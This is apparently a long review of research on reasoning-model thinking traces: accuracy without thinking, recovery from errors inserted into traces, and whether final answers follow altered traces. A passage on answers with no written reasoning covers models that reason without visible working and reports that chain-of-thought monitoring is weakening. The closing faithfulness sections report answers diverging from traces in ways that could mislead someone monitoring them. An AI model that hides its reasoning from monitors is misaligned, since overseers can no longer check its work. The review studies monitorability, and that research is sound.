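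Qwen3 was trained on examples with blank traces, but the distilled R1 models almost never skip their thinking unless forced to. If a distilled model's accuracy falls when its trace is empty, some of the loss may therefore come from the unusual input. A hybrid model like Qwen3 that does well without thinking may have been trained to put more of the solution in the response.

A low effort setting shortens the thinking but doesn't necessarily remove it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each have five or six effort settings, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

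### The NoThinking experiment

Ma and colleagues tested their method, NoThinking, mainly on the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, using seven benchmarks. Earlier experiments also used four of these: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which contain competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, which contains competition programming problems. OlympiadBench has harder mathematics problems. In MiniF2F and ProofNet, the model writes a formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean accepts or rejects.

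They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose 4 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct. Pass@1 is 6%, but pass@16 is 69%.

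With no limit on tokens, NoThinking matched normal thinking's pass@k on the two theorem-proving benchmarks at every k, with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Normal thinking had higher pass@1 on the other five benchmarks. The gap narrowed as k increased and had closed by the largest k, which was 16 or 64 depending on the benchmark. Across all seven, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

It is hard to explain why the model did about as well on theorem proving without thinking as with it, and Ma and colleagues leave the question open. The problems aren't easy, since the model proved only about 35% of MiniF2F and 6% of ProofNet even with full thinking. The ProofNet score was so low that skipping the thinking couldn't have reduced it by much.

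On one AIME problem, the model still wrote out its working when the thinking was skipped, but without the searching and doubts that appeared with normal thinking. The problem is to find xy, given that log_x(yˣ) = log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10. Bringing the exponents to the front gives x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10. The two logarithms are reciprocals, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, and xy = 25. With normal thinking, the model wrote 6,099 tokens. It reached 25 early in its trace, expressed doubt about it, tried x = 5, searched for a numerical solution and finally returned to 25. Then it derived the answer again in its response. With NoThinking, the model wrote 373 tokens and began its response by restating the problem and bringing the first exponent to the front.

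The prompts also differed in this example. The one for normal thinking included instructions to think carefully and reason step by step, while the other included instructions to give the answer "directly without any thinking process". Some of the difference in length may therefore come from the prompts rather than the change in the trace.

Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same architecture. Even with its thinking skipped, the distilled R1 did much better than this model on AIME, LiveCodeBench and the theorem-proving benchmarks. Training on long traces had apparently also improved the solutions R1 writes in its response. The NoThinking results therefore can't show that a model would do as well if it had never learned to think at length.

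### Why small token budgets favour NoThinking

In the best-known comparison, NoThinking scored 51.3% on AMC 2023 and normal thinking scored 28.9% when both used about 700 tokens per problem.

Ma and colleagues first ran NoThinking and recorded its average token use. For comparison, they then ran normal thinking with a token limit slightly below that average. If the model was still thinking when it reached the limit, they inserted the end-of-think marker and "Final Answer:", as in budget forcing.

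Most of the 28.9% probably comes from interrupted traces, an effect Nie and colleagues also found in Qwen3-8B. A model that normally thinks for thousands of tokens has hardly begun after 700, so its score reflects how well it can guess from an unfinished trace.

The limit was also stricter for normal thinking, because every run had to stop at about 700 tokens. For NoThinking, 700 was the average, so the model could write more than that on hard problems and less on easy ones.

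The result is useful to someone limited to 700 tokens per problem, but it doesn't show that thinking is unnecessary. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking had higher pass@1, although NoThinking had higher pass@k from k = 2. On LiveCodeBench, normal thinking had higher pass@1 even with small budgets. Ma and colleagues point out that an empty trace hardly shortened the output there, so the model was probably doing much of its usual reasoning in the response.

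### One right attempt among many

A high pass@k means that the model produced a right answer in at least one of its k attempts, but a user still has to find it. If 4 of 64 attempts give the right answer and 20 agree on a wrong one, a majority vote picks the wrong one.

Ma and colleagues also measured how often a vote among the model's attempts gives the right answer. The vote in the table gives more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident. The token limit applies to each attempt.

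| Benchmark and token limit | Pass@k, thinking | Pass@k, NoThinking | Vote, thinking | Vote, NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

On AIME 2025, NoThinking leads by almost 14 points in pass@k but by only one problem out of 30 after the vote. On OlympiadBench, which has many more problems, normal thinking leads by 2.7 points after the vote.

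That last row affects how to interpret another prominent result. Ma and colleagues report that NoThinking scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench, compared with 54.1% for full thinking, and was nine times faster. But the NoThinking score comes from a vote over many attempts, while the full-thinking score comes from a single attempt. When both methods use voting and a limit of 3,000 tokens, normal thinking does better, at 58.5%, although NoThinking is slightly ahead at limits of about 2,000 tokens. Much of the reported gain over full thinking therefore comes from voting.

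Pass@k is a fair measure for theorem proving because Lean can check which of the k proofs are correct. When proofs were selected this way, NoThinking proved 36.4% of the MiniF2F problems, compared with 34.8% for one attempt with full thinking, and used about a quarter of the tokens.

It isn't clear why repeated attempts help NoThinking more. Ma and colleagues measured how much the answers to each problem varied. They found no consistent difference between the methods on average, but with NoThinking the amount of variation was more even across problems. That could help, because extra attempts are useless on a problem where the model always gives the same wrong answer. The researchers don't think this explains the whole effect.

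### Easy problems and hard problems

*AdaptThink* compared the two conditions with a much higher limit of 16,000 tokens, which removes most of the bias from interrupted traces. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 answer every MATH-500 problem 16 times with normal thinking and 16 times with an empty trace. Accuracy was about the same on the first three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, with the empty trace slightly ahead on level 1, the easiest. Thinking clearly improved accuracy only on the harder problems.

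They add that thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems in levels 1 to 4. This is limited evidence against the value of thinking, because the success rate can't rise on a problem that the model already solves in all 16 attempts without thinking.

The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model needed its thinking even for grade-school arithmetic.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, empty trace | Tokens, thinking | Tokens, empty trace |
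|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 69.8% | 978 | 280 |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 67.2% | 4,887 | 658 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 14.0% | 12,073 | 2,190 |

So some models need thinking on problems that others can solve without it. The true gap on AIME may be larger than 15 points, because the thinking runs averaged 12,073 tokens and many probably hit the limit. When the trace was empty, the reasoning moved into the response, where the model wrote nearly eight times as much for an AIME problem as for a GSM8K problem (last column).

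Zhang, Lin and colleagues then trained the models to choose for themselves whether to think. The score for an output y to problem x is

A(x, y) = δ·S(y) + R(x, y) − R₀(x).

S(y) is 1 if the model skips its thinking and 0 otherwise, R(x, y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R₀(x) is the original model's average accuracy on that problem. The bonus δ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for a skipped trace. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the model solves a problem 96% of the time with thinking and 93% without. Before subtracting R₀, skipping scores an average of 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.98 and thinking scores 0.96, so the training favors skipping. If the rates are 60% and 30%, it favors thinking, which scores 0.60 against 0.35.

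The original models almost never skipped their thinking, so at first they had no skipped traces to learn from. The program therefore started half the training outputs with the end-of-think marker and the other half with a word such as "Alright".

After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs were 45% to 64% shorter on the three benchmarks, and its accuracy was 1.4 to 4.1 points higher. The training also rewarded correct answers on 40,000 mathematics problems, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from skipping the thinking.

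If a model chooses when to think, comparing the accuracy of its responses with and without thinking is misleading. *Learning When to Think* (2025), which used a similar method, found that the responses with thinking were slightly less accurate, because the model had learned to think about the harder problems.

### Models that start thinking again

An empty trace doesn't always stop a model from deliberating. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same dummy sentence that Ma and colleagues had used. They looked for signs of renewed thinking in the response, such as "wait", "let me check" or a change of approach. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses first, and the researchers checked unclear cases. On a sample, the resulting labels agreed with independent human labels 98% of the time.

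The table gives the share of responses in which the model started thinking again.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26% | 2% | 6% |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 17% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 | 93% | 60% | 87% |

The rate rises steeply with difficulty for every model. On AIME, the dummy sentence usually fails to prevent thinking. Koh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B often writes a second end-of-think marker after its thinking has been skipped.

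Zhu and Li conclude from studies of this kind that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when told to skip it, while models trained by imitation consistently comply. These counts don't fit that rule, because the distilled R1, which learned by imitation, resumed thinking more often than Qwen3-32B on all three benchmarks. Qwen3 more likely complies because it was trained on empty traces.

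When the models did comply, they often got the answer wrong. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 51 percentage points lower than with normal thinking on the same questions, and the distilled model's was 25 points lower. Zhu and colleagues single out the distilled model's drop from 75% to 25% on AIME as especially stark, but it complied on only four AIME problems, so the drop was from three right answers to one.

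The losses may be so large because the prompt also included an instruction to put the answer immediately after the phrase "The final answer is". Some responses consisted of only that phrase and a number, so they lacked a worked solution as well as a trace. NoThinking responses still included a worked solution.

Some of the wrong answers were close. One problem asked for the point on the curve (t³ + 7, −3t² − 6t − 5) at t = 2. The correct answer is (15, −29), and QwQ-32B answered (15, −23). It got the first coordinate right but made a mistake in the second, which takes more calculation, and it had no written steps to check.

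Zhu and colleagues also looked for a sign that a model was about to resume thinking. They measured the perplexity of the dummy sentence, which is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the N tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and 10 means that it was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sentence's perplexity was 19% to 42% higher in cases where the model later resumed thinking. A claim to have finished thinking was apparently less expected after a hard question. This is only a correlation, since difficulty could raise the perplexity and also cause the renewed thinking.

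In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues stopped the models from attending to the question while writing the response. This ended the renewed thinking in 14% to 26% of cases on GSM8K, 4% to 7% on MATH-500 and none on AIME. The models then got about half of the affected problems wrong. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppressed thinking was useful. But a model that can't look back at the question may also lose track of the numbers, which would cause mistakes with or without thinking.

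### Answers with no written reasoning at all

Making a model give only its answer is a much stricter test, because it has to do all its work in the computation that produces the first few tokens of the answer. Models are getting better at this, and researchers have begun to measure how hard a problem models can solve this way.

According to 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that GPT-6 Astra can, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how much computation the model needs. A student may spend much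 of the time looking for an approach that the model can recall at once. We also can't tell from these estimates whether a model needs its trace for a particular problem.

The network's design could explain part of the jump. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that in a standard model, a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only through a written token. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do a longer chain of calculations without writing. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

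Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has a similar effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of a model's development affects what it can do without written reasoning. This ability improved as the pretrained model got better at predicting text, measured by lower perplexity, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

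Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, but expect such monitoring to get harder as models improve. draganover also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

If the trend continues, skipping the trace will hurt performance less and less on any fixed set of problems. Newer models may not need the trace on benchmarks where models needed it in 2025, so experimenters will need harder problems to find out where they do.

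Recent models can answer more accurately when meaningless text precedes the answer. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that rows of dots didn't help. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, made to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt included filler such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …" before the answer. The filler contains no results, but the model runs a round of computation at each filler token, and the answer can draw on those activations. A dummy sentence in an otherwise empty trace could help in the same way, so it isn't necessarily equivalent to having no trace.

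## Can a model recover from errors inserted into its thinking?

Inserting an error tests what a model does when part of its thinking is wrong, whereas emptying the trace tests whether it can manage without thinking. If an experimenter changes the product in the baker's trace to a false 158, removes everything after it, and lets the model continue, the model might ignore the change and write "168 minus 95 is 73", explicitly correct the mistake, or use 158 and get 63.

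### Seven changes at five positions

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved all of these problems, so a wrong answer after a change was probably due to the change. The researchers cut each reasoning trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes at each cut, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as recovering on a problem if at least five of the eight were right.

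Two of the changes were harmless. An ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, either added a correct step or paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut. Two others added noise by scattering random characters through the last step or replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening sentence of a trace on an unrelated topic.

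Most models almost always recovered from each of the seven changes. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 did worst, and early changes generally did more damage than late ones. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the smallest model.

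Recovery often made the traces longer. The paper's abstract gives an increase of more than 200%, but the average increase was that high only for the Wikipedia text. The table shows the change in length across nine models, not counting the inserted text.

| Change | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters | +86% | +18% |
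| Wikipedia paragraph | +229% | +158% |
| Wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| Invented fact | +64% | +20% |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +96% | +35% |

Two models raise the Wikipedia average. The smallest distilled R1 wrote 665% more and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 625% more, while the other seven wrote 110% more on average. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote 404% more after a correct step, so recovering from errors can't explain its increases. The other eight models wrote only 9% to 32% more after a wrong step.

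### Paraphrasing and doubt

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to leave the reasoning intact. Von Recum and colleagues think it does this by removing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". They used a language model to label which of the 20 sentences after each change cast doubt on the earlier reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose after the other changes, especially noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase, it was only 7.6%, close to the 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models seem to have continued in the paraphrase's more assertive style, and seven of the nine also wrote shorter traces.

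The paraphrases may also have done harm by changing the meaning of the original text. GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematics paraphrases with the originals and rated 7 as not equivalent.

The researchers also tried adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. If a lack of doubt caused the harm, this should have repaired some of it. Recovery rose by 3.0 percentage points after a paraphrase at the 10% cut, but by only 0.2 points at the 90% cut. These small gains don't strongly support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because a single "Wait" can't undo a change of style and recovery rates were already high. "Wait" helped far more after the start of an unrelated trace, where it raised recovery by 20.5 points at the 10% cut. After a wrong step, it added less than one point at every cut.

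Expressions of doubt don't always mean that a model has found an error. After another model added a correct step, the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

### Text placed at the start of the thinking

An earlier study had found much worse recovery. For *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put text at the very start of the thinking, before the model had written anything, and let it continue from there. They used four kinds of text:

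- rambling that contained nothing about the problem
- a trace for a completely different question
- a trace for a slightly altered version of the question
- a trace for the right question that ended in a wrong answer.

All four kinds of inserted text lowered the accuracy of five distilled R1 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming questions. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

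The models could often recognize the same text as unhelpful when asked to judge it. The larger ones were almost perfect at spotting a trace for a different question, yet they did badly when that trace was at the start of their own thinking. They were much worse at spotting a wrong solution to the right question, and were better at solving the question themselves than at spotting the wrong solution.

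Larger models were also worse at recovering from short irrelevant text. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of a trace for a different question, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. They read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued with the irrelevant problem. In 29 of the 30, it had stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check its work on the wrong problem. They also read 30 successes. In 16 the model had noticed the mismatch while thinking, in 9 it had returned to the right question in its response, and in 5 it had guessed the answer by luck.

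When the inserted text was a wrong solution or a full trace for an altered question, adding "But wait, let me think again" to it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

### Why the two studies disagree

The position of the inserted text explains part of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues made their earliest changes 10% of the way through the trace, when the model had usually restated the problem and begun to solve it. Li and Goyal (2025) compared positions directly in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupting each of 15 open-weight models with part of a trace it had written for another question. The interruption did the most harm at the very start, and much less after 20% of the original trace.

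A follow-up experiment kept the first paragraph of the original trace in front of every interruption, and 13 of the 15 models then recovered more than 83.5% of the time. That paragraph mostly repeats the question, which is already in the prompt, but it apparently helps to keep the thinking on the right problem.

A model can recover from an interruption even when another model wrote the reasoning before it. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by having a different model continue after the change. The distilled Llama model recovered on 93.8% of problems when it continued QwQ-32B's traces and on 94.0% when it continued its own. The smallest distilled R1 recovered on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces. So the model that continues matters much more than the model that wrote the earlier text. This assumes that the earlier text is about the right problem, and Yang and colleagues gave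 their models no such text.

Yang and colleagues also inserted much more text, between a tenth of a trace and a whole one, whereas the unrelated text in the later study was a single sentence. A complete trace ends with a finished answer, which gives the model few cues to continue thinking.

Recovery rates also depend on the choice of problems. Li and Goyal found that models recovered 74.9% of the time on average on mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. The average was about 54% on questions chosen separately for each model because it had answered them correctly. Some of this drop may be unrelated to the interruption, since a model can fail when it retries a question it has solved once. Still, von Recum and colleagues found near-complete recovery on problems that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved, which must have been easy for the larger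 models. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, used nearly all the questions in their benchmarks.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the models Li and Goyal tested, but it recovered only 33.4% of the time on the shared questions, compared with 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Late errors can do more harm than early ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% for a wrong number in the second step. Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model and writes short solutions, so the last step is practically the answer. A reasoning model has often reached its answer well before the last tenth of a long trace, which is probably why Scalena and colleagues found that corrupting numbers after the commitment boundary mostly left the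 answer unchanged.

### Can training improve recovery?

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, some of which came with a first step containing one deliberate error. They rewarded only the final answer. This model solved 24 of 100 test problems with flawed first steps, compared with 19 for a model trained without the errors and 20 for the original model. Each trained model solved 41 of 100 problems with no inserted error, up from 31 for the original.

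The gain of five problems could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap. They suggest that ordinary training makes models more vulnerable to errors, but this rests on a difference of one problem. Training limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for rechecking. Qwen3-4B averaged nearly five times that many tokens on MATH-500 in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

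Other results suggest that inserted errors may not be the best training material. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training on examples with inserted errors did not teach models to correct themselves, even when the errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. When Li and Goyal used ordinary reinforcement learning on two small models that had learned by imitation and recovered poorly, recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%. They suggest that reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts, while imitation shows it only successful ones.

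### Errors spread further on harder problems

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) examines how task difficulty affects recovery, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary Google model that writes its reasoning in the response. Jia and Mu took problems the model had solved, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the inserted error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult logic, language and arithmetic tasks. Without inserted errors, the model's accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

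These rates alone can't show that difficulty was the cause, because the type of error also differed between benchmarks. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other benchmarks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was correct. To separate the two effects, they tested both types of error on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

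| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error did more damage on the harder task. The size of a numerical error made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number did as much harm as doubling it.

Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to the combined results and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. The 0.8% figure understates the effect of type. In the table, a wrong number on multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer more than three times as often as a false statement did, but the statistical model's multistep arithmetic category contained only numerical errors, so much of their extra effect would have counted as difficulty. The type of error seems to matter most when the error damages the calculation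 itself. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical errors did slightly less harm than false statements.

The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from MMLU, where the question format and the types of false statement were the same throughout. Inserted errors led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where the model normally got 93% right, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right. With four options per question, many of the right answers in college mathematics must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change might overturn. Jia and Mu could have measured how often this happens by also inserting a harmless change, like the correct step that von Recum and colleagues added, but they inserted only errors.

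Llama-3.1-8B, another ordinary model, showed the same order across benchmarks, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rates were only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to a self-checking habit the model acquired through reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained its distilled models by imitation. A simpler explanation is that, for this model, Jia and Mu altered steps in the response, after the end-of-think marker, and not in the thinking trace. The model could presumably still draw on its full, unaltered thinking, so the low rates are weak evidence of how it handles errors in the trace.

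### Did the model ignore the error or find it?

A correct answer after an inserted error doesn't by itself show how much the trace matters to the model's answer. The model may have ignored the trace and worked from the question, or it may have read the trace closely enough to find the error.

A correction that identifies the mistake is the clearest evidence that a model read the inserted text closely. After von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 rejected it and restated the correct condition from the problem. The length of the traces also suggests that most models didn't start again. Starting again would repeat the work before the cut, which averaged half the trace across the five positions, but a wrong step lengthened the trace by only 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. These models probably kept using most of the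 earlier reasoning, whether or not they noticed the error.

In many recoveries, the model doesn't mention the error, and researchers have found these cases hard to classify. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations with right answers into those that ignored the error and those that corrected it. Across four versions of its instructions, the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one example, the inserted step gave the value of not(True) as True, but the continuation used the correct value, False, without comment. The language model classified this as a correction under the main version of the instructions and as ignoring the error under a stricter version.

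Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97.4%, but their agreed labels matched the paper's on only 76.0%. They labelled as "ignored" 86 of 119 continuations that the paper counted as corrections. Under their definition, a model ignored the error if it didn't show that it had seen it. Their close agreement shows that this definition was clear, but not what happened inside the model. A model can also follow inserted text without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention doesn't mean that the text had no effect.

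The labels for wrong answers were more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard. There, the two people checked 35 continuations that an automatic rule had marked wrong and found that 14 were right, because the software had misread the answers. In a small random sample of 25 answers from this benchmark, they counted 6 wrong, while the paper had counted 11. The 40.9% is therefore probably too high, though errors still did the most damage on BIG-Bench Hard and the least on GSM8K.

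In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake at the start of the models' thinking. On GSM8K, three distilled R1 models finished their thinking with a wrong result but gave the right answer in their response in 55% to 78% of cases. In one case, the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 led the trace to conclude $20, but the response gave the correct answer, $18. The paper interprets this silent recovery as a sign that the models detected the error without mentioning it in the trace. The three models corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

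Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. In one test they hid the question, and in another they made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery persisted in both. It also persisted on newly written problems, so the models weren't just recalling memorized answers. But a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model that couldn't see the question could still take the numbers from the trace, ignore the trace's conclusion and solve the problem again.

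Phan and colleagues' experiment with activations is better evidence for detection. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations during silent recoveries and during responses to undamaged traces, then added or subtracted this difference while the model was writing. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted GSM8K errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. When they translated the difference into words, "wrongly" and "Nope" ranked highest for this model. Something like error detection therefore affects recovery, although a general push towards rechecking could have the same effect in a model that hadn't noticed the particular mistake.

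The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. Without any inserted error, the thinking of the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and the response was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Inserted errors are probably easier to overcome because they mostly affect problems the model can solve, while its own errors tend to occur on problems that are difficult for it.

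## Does the final answer follow an altered trace, and does the model say so?

Suppose an experimenter changes 168 to 158 in the baker's trace. The trace may or may not conclude that 63 rolls are left. If it does, the response may still give 73. If the response gives 63, the model may or may not mention the false product when a user asks how it got that answer. The change can lose its effect at any one of these steps but not the others, so comparing final answers can't show where that happened.

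### From a step to the trace's conclusion

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, altered the steps and conclusions of reasoning traces in separate experiments. They tested four distilled R1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B, and Skywork-OR1-32B, which is the largest of the four distilled models with further reinforcement learning. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and the "global facts" part of MMLU. In the main results, the models continued traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

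A trace has "intra-draft faithfulness" if its conclusion depends on all the steps before it, or if the model openly rejects the steps it doesn't use. Xiong and colleagues tested this by inserting a step early, midway or late in the trace that restated the answer options wrongly. The step either moved the options to different letters or changed the option the trace had originally chosen so that it was no longer correct. It began with either "Let me check the options again" or "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in".

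Let c be the trace's original conclusion, c′ its conclusion after the insertion, and φ(c) the conclusion that the inserted step implies. The trace counts as faithful if

c′ = c when the model explicitly rejects the step, and

c′ = φ(c) when it doesn't.

If the step moves the chosen option from B to C, for example, the model should either point out the mistake and keep B, or conclude C. Average scores ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA-Diamond and from 49% to 68% on MMLU. Larger models generally scored higher.

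The "Wait" version usually had more influence. When the letters moved, QwQ-32B's score on GPQA-Diamond was 69% with "Wait" and 40% with the plain check. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking makes a model re-evaluate its reasoning, but the "Wait" version also claimed a reliable source, which alone could explain the difference.

Some of the failures look sensible. In one, the inserted list put 19% at C, but QwQ-32B kept its original answer, "B) 19%", without mentioning the change. The question still listed 19% as B, so this was the right way to report its choice. It counted as a failure only because the model didn't openly reject the new list.

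### From the conclusion to the response

To test the link between the trace and the response, Xiong and colleagues left the reasoning in place and added a wrong conclusion at the end. The conclusion was either a bare statement that another option was the most appropriate or a short argument for that option, written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then either wrote a normal response or had to answer immediately.

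They measure "draft-to-answer faithfulness" in two ways. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the normal and immediate answers agree. Draft-answer consistency is the share in which the answer matches the trace's altered conclusion. The table gives consistency on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Bare statement, normal response | Bare statement, immediate answer | Argument, normal response | Argument, immediate answer |
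|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 7B | 23% | 77% | 20% | 39% |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 41% | 72% | 27% | 34% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 24% | 47% | 54% | 60% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 17% | 40% | 43% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 17% | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 15% | 24% | 28% | 54% |

When the models responded normally, their answers differed from the altered conclusion in 46% to 85% of cases. They mostly followed it more often when they answered immediately, which suggests that they reasoned again in their normal responses, as Koh and colleagues found after early exits.

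An answer can contradict the altered conclusion and still follow the rest of the trace, because the original reasoning is still there. If the baker's trace correctly works out 73 and then ends "the final answer should be 63", a response of 73 agrees with everything except the last sentence. Xiong and colleagues accept that such departures can improve accuracy, but they worry that someone monitoring the trace would expect the wrong answer.

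High draft reliance doesn't show that the trace determines the answer. QwQ-32B had the highest draft reliance on GPQA-Diamond (84%) and the lowest average consistency (20%). It usually gave the same answer with or without room to explain, but that answer seldom matched the one at the end of its altered trace.

Further reinforcement learning seems to have weakened this link. Average consistency was 41% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 and 30% for Skywork-OR1. On MMLU, consistency fell from 82% to 50%, but part of that drop may be because Skywork-OR1's responses there often became repetitive.

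Phan and colleagues checked four models on GSM8K and MATH-500 without editing their traces, and the trace and the response were both right or both wrong in at least 97% of cases. This agreement alone doesn't show that the response depends on the trace.

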